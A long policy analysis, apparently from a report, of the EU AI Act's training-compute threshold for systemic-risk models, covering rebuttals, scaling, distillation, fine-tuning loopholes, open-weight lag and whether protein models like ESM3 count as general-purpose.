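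A provider can try to keep its model out of the class by arguing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. These arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has a much better chance with a mediocre model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 3 × 10^26.

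According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk for other reasons. Safeguards do not count as such a reason, because the Commission takes the view in its guidelines that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Hacker and colleagues objected to this result.

A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

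### The case for compute as a first filter

Before a model's release, regulators have little information about it besides its training compute. There are no user numbers or incidents yet, and until training ends there are no final test results. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure at this stage. A developer can estimate it in advance and at little cost. Outsiders can also check it, because a company that rents out computing power knows how much it supplied and can confirm the amount without revealing how the model works.

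A compute threshold is also hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which will usually be less risky. And since the cost of training is proportional to compute, the threshold places the duties on well-funded developers and spares small ones.

Most importantly for the argument, compute tracks capability on average. Researchers have found that a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people tend to use them more widely and rely on them more, so their mistakes do more harm.

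*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute with two other measures, risk and model capabilities. Measuring risk directly would be ideal, as regulators do in aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the chance that a language model will lead to a biological attack nearly that precisely. Testing a model's capabilities is more feasible and is a better guide to risk than compute, but it comes later and takes more work. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to select the models that deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to decide whether a model needs further safety measures.

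Heim and Koessler also want compute thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". They think a threshold should give regulators early knowledge of powerful models and make companies invest in understanding the risks, and that the findings should determine which safety measures are necessary. They would allow precautionary measures from the start, provided that companies may drop any that prove unnecessary. They consider the AI Act mostly consistent with this approach. Article 55 mainly requires providers to look for risks, and what they must do next depends on what they find. Cybersecurity is an exception, since providers must protect the model whatever the tests show.

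The fact that outsiders could verify a provider's compute is an advantage only if someone does so, and the EU has made less use of outside checks than this defence suggests. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other organisations complained in an open letter to European leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute.

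### From compute to capability

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers add compute and keep the design and training method the same. They are less helpful for comparing models from different laboratories or years. In a test by Epoch AI, benchmark scores gave only a rough estimate of a model's training compute. Epoch took language models with known training compute, left out one at a time, and estimated the missing model's compute from its benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and in some cases by about five.

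Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its benchmark scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it above the threshold. Training compute and benchmark scores are correlated strongly enough to separate a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^26. For models within a factor of two or three of the threshold, compute is a poor guide to which are more capable.

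In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned more generally whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that some of her concerns are relevant, but argue that she overlooks what makes compute useful, misunderstands what a threshold is for, and describes existing rules inaccurately. They also share some of her concern about obsolescence. They agree that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and they want regulators to update their thresholds. Their defence therefore assumes that regulators will keep thresholds current, and the EU has not yet changed its own.

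Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that training compute is a sufficient criterion for risk, "or even necessary". They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. They argue mainly that a law should not favour one technical design over another without good reason. The compute threshold does this because it can treat two equally capable models differently if one developer used a huge training run and the other used fine-tuning or distillation. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project and have a commercial interest in the outcome, though the authors alone are responsible for its content. Their argument is sound but limited, and Heim and Koessler can reply that every measure available before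 training has some such bias.

A newer difficulty is that the threshold leaves out inference compute, the computation a deployed model uses to answer, because Recital 111 covers only computation before deployment. Reasoning models often solve harder problems if they can work at greater length before they answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much inference compute its user pays for.

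Reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is above the threshold. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their benchmark scores, because the extra computation at answer time may distort the relationship between the two. It assumes that o1 and o3 are above the threshold, partly because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It thinks the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below it. Inference compute therefore matters less for the largest reasoning models, which are above the threshold anyway, than for small ones that perform far better than their training compute would suggest.

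### From capability to risk

How much risk a model's capabilities create depends partly on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI, how able they are to do it, and how well a society can cope with attacks and failures. If software companies get much better at fixing flaws, a model that is good at finding them becomes less dangerous, even though its capabilities and training compute haven't changed.

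Capable models can also be fairly harmless, and weaker ones can be dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and rely partly on other regulation to deal with dangerous models that took little compute to train. Meyers and colleagues add that much of the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own in changing settings, depends on how they are deployed. An agent that can only read a company's calendar is less dangerous than one that can make payments, even if both run on the same model.

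Article 55 accounts for some of this variation, but only for models already classified as having systemic risk, and using a model in a risky setting does not increase its training compute.

### Two kinds of error

A compute threshold can go wrong by including a harmless model or by leaving out a dangerous one.

| | Trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Trained with less |
|---|---|---|
| Model poses a serious large-scale risk | In the class, as intended | Missed, unless the Commission designates it |
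| Model poses no such risk | Caught needlessly, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Outside the class, as intended |

Moving the compute threshold reduces one type of error, either missing dangerous models or including harmless ones, but increases the other. In a hypothetical set of ten models, the five dangerous ones took 0.4, 2, 6, 20 and 50 times 10^25 FLOP to train, and the five harmless ones took 0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 12 times 10^25. The dangerous models used more compute on average, as defenders of the threshold would expect, but the two groups overlap.

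| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 1 |

No threshold sorts all ten correctly. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs better information about each model, such as test results.

The defence that compute is only a first filter works much better for harmless models that the threshold includes than for dangerous models that it leaves out. The provider's tests can reveal that an included model is harmless, in which case the mistake has only created some unnecessary work. The Act requires no such tests for a model below the threshold, so the failure to include a dangerous one may go unnoticed. Meyers and colleagues point out that the gap continues after release. Providers of general-purpose models outside the class have no duty to monitor their models on the market or report serious incidents,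 and the Act does not require them to exchange information about such incidents with the firms that build on their models.

Both errors also grow if the threshold stays fixed. As training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute, and as budgets grow, more unremarkable models pass 10^25. Heim and Koessler therefore find it unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but evidence that models at the current level pose little risk would be a reason to raise it, as would the growing number of smaller firms that can afford to cross it.

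Whether the training-compute threshold should rise over time depends partly on its purpose. If it is meant to identify models above some absolute level of danger, progress in other models is no reason to raise it, because a model that could help an attacker in 2024 can still do so in 2026. If it is meant to identify the leading models, it has to rise as they improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second purpose, and the European Commission has said that it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Raising the threshold can therefore be consistent with the Act and still exempt models from the systemic-risk rules when they are as dangerous as before.

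### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It found another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. It does not count later versions built on the same training run, and its list includes models from outside Europe whether or not they are on the EU market. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the real number of models above the threshold is almost certainly higher by December 2026.

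Many of the 33 entries are rough estimates, because developers often don't publish a model's size or the amount of training data. Epoch AI gives a figure for 25 of the 33. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, are above 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from the other 23, including GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25.

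The threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was close to the frontier when legislators settled on it in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released that year, took 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI has since found that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The threshold is therefore about half of GPT-4's training compute but only about one-fiftieth of Grok 4's.

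Raising the threshold once would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to 80, depending on how much companies invest and how many compete at the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

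### The dispute over changing the number

Like France and Germany, industry groups want a higher threshold, and they have asked for 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers less capable models than legislators intended. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of two models from the Paris company Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Both would lose the presumption of systemic risk at 10^26, which gives France a stake in the change.

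In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that safety experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the Code of Practice, also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest the presumption under Article 52, so the proposal is presumably to make this clearer or easier. Combining the two changes makes sense because a good rebuttal procedure would let the Commission keep the threshold fairly low, and so miss fewer dangerous models, while letting providers of harmless models leave the class. Raising the threshold alone would spare those providers the trouble, but it would also remove the check on every model between the old and new thresholds.

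The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, according to its *General FAQ*. It preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules, and planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. The 2026 amendment then did not change the threshold.

In February 2026, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal Commission note. The Commission gave top priority to procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models and lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and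 governments had urged one.

As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act to change it. Uuk mentions no decision on the threshold in his account of the AI Board's 18 November meeting. The Board is due to meet again in early March. A change adopted now would not apply immediately, because Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

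## Smaller, distilled and fine-tuned models below the threshold

Providers of general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have no duty to test them for large-scale dangers, so a dangerous model can easily go unnoticed. How often that happens depends on how much capability developers can get from modest compute or transfer from a larger model.

### Strong models that took little compute

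The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time.

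OpenAI's small reasoning models from 2025 are a similar case, although OpenAI has not published their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At their highest reasoning settings, o3-mini scores 2.29 and o4-mini 2.47. Epoch AI thinks both small models are probably below the threshold, and estimates that GPT-4.5's training compute was more than six times the threshold. If it is right, the presumption covers GPT-4.5 but not two models that are more capable on this scale.

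It is harder to name a leading model of 2026 that is certainly below 10^25 FLOP, because developers rarely disclose training compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Quite a few took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A model just under 10^26 is still at almost ten times the EU's threshold, so this does not prove that any Claude model falls outside the presumption of systemic risk. But it weakens the case for raising the threshold to 10^26, as industry groups have asked, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models would then fall outside the presumption, including some that were at the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public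 estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which is a reason for caution about outside counts of models above any threshold.

Kaplan's other figures help explain how models improve without a much larger training run. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on the version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The computation used for reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold.

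### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of capability. They assume that

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k determines how much the score rises with more compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score a year later with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

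This estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and with statistical error the range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold. For a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
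| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. Their central estimate is still the best single figure, and it fits DeepSeek-V3 reasonably well. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained V3, a stronger model, with about a sixth as much compute.

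If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take less than 10^23 after about two and a half years. A model with that capability would then not meet even the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, and its provider might have no duties under the model chapter unless the Commission treated the model as an exception. The Commission originally suggested a lower figure, 10^22, in its consultation working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission says it raised the figure tenfold because several of the original examples below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

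However, better methods do not allow a developer with a fixed amount of compute to keep up with the leaders. Ho and colleagues estimate that such a developer gains about 0.3 points of capability a year, while the frontier advances by about 0.55. A developer who always trains just below the threshold would therefore fall further behind each year, even though its models would improve annually by nearly twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The widening gap is much less reassuring if risk depends on what a model can do rather than on how far it is behind the frontier.

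### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without the developer repeating the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold efficiency estimate because the student's own training compute does not reflect everything that went into the model.

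Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of a student model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but counts the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter teacher generates 2 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, even if training the teacher took 4 × 10^25.

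The rule on private data can push a student over the threshold when the developer discards most of what the teacher writes. If the teacher writes ten times as much text and the developer keeps only the best tenth, generating the data alone takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the developer trains on text that is already public, it counts only the 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for training the student. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. A developer that buys the teacher's answers from another company must count the compute used to generate them, because the data are private, but it may not know how large the teacher is.

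Whether a distilled model counts as a systemic-risk model may also depend on who distills it. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a laboratory trims one of its systemic-risk models and trains the smaller version further, the result probably remains a systemic-risk model. A student model that has its own pre-training run looks more like a separate model with its own compute total. The Commission acknowledges that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

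Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that distillation generally produces a new model, and that this is even clearer when a different company owns the teacher model. The company that distills the model then becomes a provider, but if the student model is below the threshold, it normally has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model individually. They therefore suggest presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the same level of capability, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption would put the burden of proof on the developer most likely to know where the training data came from. However, it would also cover many students that are much weaker than their teachers, and regulators would need a way to detect undisclosed distillation.

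### How long the frontier's lead lasts

The main reply to these examples is that the most dangerous abilities still appear first in models above the threshold. The available measurements support this, although most compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' method, to estimate how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average gap of three months. For the period since January 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

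The gap is larger for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning using questions about 60 photographs of furniture assembly.

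| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Comparable figures for biological tests are scarce, which is unfortunate because help with biological weapons is one of the dangers that worry regulators most.

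Open-weight models can exceed the threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above it. If the best open-weight models of 2026 are also above it, open-weight models below the threshold trail the frontier by more than the table shows.

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. If the ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a developer can reproduce it with 10^25 after about 15 months. If it first appears at 5 × 10^26, roughly the compute of the largest known training run, this takes about 26 months. If the requirement falls fiftyfold a year, these times shrink to about 7 and 12 months, and distillation could shorten them further. Models above the threshold therefore have a lead, but it probably lasts between several months and about two years.

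A lead of that length is useful. The providers of the leading models must look for the new danger and report what they find, so the AI Office learns what to expect from smaller models. Software companies can use the best models to fix flaws before attackers with cheaper models find them. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall, because the danger from a given level of capability also depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

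But the provider of a smaller model, trained with say 5 × 10^24 FLOP, has no legal duty to check whether it is dangerous, even if it can do what a systemic-risk model did a year earlier. The smaller model may even be more dangerous in practice if its weights are open. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, whereas the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse and block users, as Semafor points out. If defenders have not used the months between the two models to prepare, there will also be fewer safeguards when the smaller one is released.

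The Commission's moving standard for high-impact capabilities widens this gap, because a small model that equals the best models of 2024 does not qualify in 2026. Hacker and Holweg would fix the standard at what the best models could do when the Act entered into force in August 2024, or at another point that moves only slowly. They argue that a constantly moving standard does not fit with the fixed compute threshold in Article 51, and that a model should not leave the systemic-risk class when its risks are unchanged. On their reading, a small model that matched the best models of August 2024 would have high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute.

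Their argument about risk is convincing, but their argument about the Act's text is weaker. Article 3(64) gives no date for the comparison, and the Commission can adjust the threshold in Article 51. A fixed level would also bring in more models every year, until it covered many that nobody regards as dangerous.

### When someone else modifies a model

A developer can also start from a finished model and train it further. The European Commission treats that developer as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens of a company's own documents takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less.

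Fine-tuning rarely comes near the one-third limit. The largest ordinary case that Heim and Koessler know of reached 14 percent. Large-scale reinforcement learning could exceed the limit, however. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that everything OpenAI did after pre-training may have accounted for 40 percent of o1's total compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

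The limit is relative because the same fine-tuning data require more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat two firms differently for fine-tuning on the same data if one used a larger model. But a relative limit leads to odd results for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Another firm with access to the weights could use 10^26 FLOP to modify it, ten times the threshold for systemic risk, without reaching a third of the original training compute.

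If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The modifier of a very large model may therefore face a much stricter limit because the original provider kept its compute secret.

A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit takes on the full set of duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the firm must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. If the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, the firm has only the basic duties, and only for the modification, unless total compute now exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For example, it documents the new training data and leaves the rest to the original provider.

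### Splitting the training between firms

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a way around a compute threshold, in which a developer takes a model trained with less compute than the threshold and fine-tunes it on general data. The two stages together exceed the threshold, but neither does alone. The Commission's final guidelines largely prevent this when one provider performs both stages, because that provider must count all the compute used over the model's whole life.

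The problem remains when the firms are independent. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. The first company's own total is still 8 × 10^24, so neither company has to notify the Commission.

According to Hacker and Holweg's analysis of the draft guidelines, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute over 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They welcomed this rule because it kept firms from avoiding regulation by dividing up the work. The final text on modified models does not include it. The gap is narrow for a single modification, because adding less than a third of the original compute can bring a model over the threshold only if the original took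 at least 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A chain of modifications by different firms could start from a model trained with less compute.

### Judging a modification by its effects

The more serious objection to the one-third rule is that compute may have little to do with how a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards with far less compute than the rule requires. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a drawback of any threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning, and adds that firms could evade such a threshold by stopping just short of it. Hacker and Holweg point to "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly.

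They illustrate the legal gap with an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and turns it into a chatbot that spreads hate. If only the original provider has duties under Article 55, nobody has to assess the effects of the modification. The original provider did not make the change and may not know about it, and the rules for high-risk systems do not cover an ordinary chatbot.

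The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If users commonly and predictably weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, its provider should consider this in the Article 55 assessment before release. This division of labour is sensible because one well-funded laboratory can study the problem once for thousands of downstream firms. But it works only for systemic-risk models, so when somebody fine-tunes a model below the threshold, neither the original provider nor the modifier has to look for systemic risks.

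Hacker and Holweg propose to keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute limit or if the review revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on hate speech would reveal such a risk, while fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data normally would not. The review would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents. An ordinary company archive would rarely create a major risk, but a nuclear regulator's files could. The modifier would take on the Article 55 duties only if the modification changed systemic risk, and the basic duties if it changed other risks.

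This proposal targets harm better than a compute limit alone, but it has drawbacks. Many small firms would have to judge whether a risk is "major", and each would have a reason to conclude that it isn't. The legal basis is also uncertain, because Hacker and Holweg rely by analogy on the modification rules in Article 25, which cover changes to high-risk systems but not changes to general-purpose models. Someone who removes a model's safeguards in order to misuse it will not carry out a review first, so the proposal would mainly affect careless firms, which may well outnumber deliberate misusers.

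Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest looking at the model's behaviour instead, by testing it before and after a modification and measuring the difference. Their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but they are outside experts and it does not represent the Commission's position.

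Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles, which record the level a model reaches in each of four cognitive domains. If a model scores 4, 4, 3 and 3 before a modification and 4, 5, 3 and 5 afterwards, the changes add up to a distance of 3. Regulators could treat the modified model as a new one if the distance exceeds a set limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a limit, because they consider it a policy choice. They also describe a method that compares answers to individual test questions. It is better at detecting narrow changes but depends more on the testers' choice of questions.

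Testing takes time and money, so they considered cheaper indicators, including compute, cost and the amount of training data. They conclude that experiments would first have to show that an indicator predicts changes in behaviour, separately for each common method of modification. They also note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. The one-third rule is such an indicator, and the Commission's guidelines cite no experiments to support the fraction.

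Capability profiles would still miss one of the main dangers. If fine-tuning stops a model from refusing to help with an attack but leaves its skills unchanged, the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' profiles is close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave the details to future work.

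| Test | Small modification that weakens safeguards | Very large modification with harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third of original compute | Modifier is not a provider | Modifier is a provider |
| Compute or consequence scanning | Modifier is a provider | Modifier is a provider, unless it has strong evidence that the risk is unchanged |
| Change in capability profile | Probably not a new model | Depends on how much the capabilities change |

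Liability law provides some protection after harm occurs. Member states have until December 2026 to implement the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and treats a firm that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a modifier who counts as a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer under the directive. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not discrimination or defamation, for which victims must rely on national law.

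## Biological models that do not count as general-purpose

Providers of language models below the compute threshold still have the basic duties of Article 53, but providers of many biological models have no duties under the model chapter because those models do not count as general-purpose. Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that the Commission therefore cannot designate any other model as having systemic risk, however capable it is.

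The critics' main example is ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the Act's criteria and concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it but should.

### What ESM3 does

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which largely determine what they do. The model ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as tokens, much as a language model represents text. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, trained it to predict hidden tokens. A user supplies what is known, such as part of the structure or a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest step by step.

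EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a laboratory test with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. The researchers gave the model the structure of a few positions at the core of the natural protein, then made and tested 96 of its designs. One glowed faintly, although it was unlike any known natural protein. Starting from that design, they tested another 96 and found one about as bright as natural versions. It differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions, a difference the company equates with more than 500 million years of evolution.

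### Is a protein model general?

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for many downstream systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since other software can use its output to rank or screen candidate proteins. It also performs several tasks, including predicting a protein's structure, labelling its function and designing new sequences. But these tasks all concern proteins, and the Act does not define generality or specify whether breadth within one field is enough.

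The recitals don't settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Recital 97 calls for a definition based on a model's key functional characteristics but doesn't define generality. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, without human labels. Every version of ESM3 has at least 1.4 billion parameters, so Recital 98 provides the best argument for counting it as general-purpose. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video, which suggests something much broader than a protein model.

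In questions and answers published before its guidelines, the European Commission accepted that a model can be general even if its developer made it especially good at tasks "in a specific domain". This supports the critics a little, but the statement applies at least as well to a language model specialised in law or medicine as to a model trained only on protein data.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines weigh against classifying ESM3 as general-purpose. Their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does none of these. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 receives no human language as input. This is slightly too strong, because EvolutionaryScale shows that users can enter function keywords, such as the name of an enzyme family, though they cannot converse with the model. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples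 that are not general-purpose. If breadth within one field were enough, a large weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature might qualify too.

Hopkins sees two ways around the language requirement. One is to treat protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines do not expressly limit the word to human language. This reading is strained, because the Commission's reasons for singling out language refer to text and speech. The better argument relies on the exception for models that fail the indicative test but are unusually general. Hopkins argues that ESM3 qualifies because it stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function. Hopkins would also count narrower biological models that combine well with one another, but that seems to stretch the Act too far, since Article 3(63) concerns what a single model can do.

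### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

Excluding biological models fits poorly with other parts of the Act. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Recital 110 includes chemical and biological risks among systemic risks and mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Qureshi and colleagues infer that the legislators were thinking beyond models that use human language.

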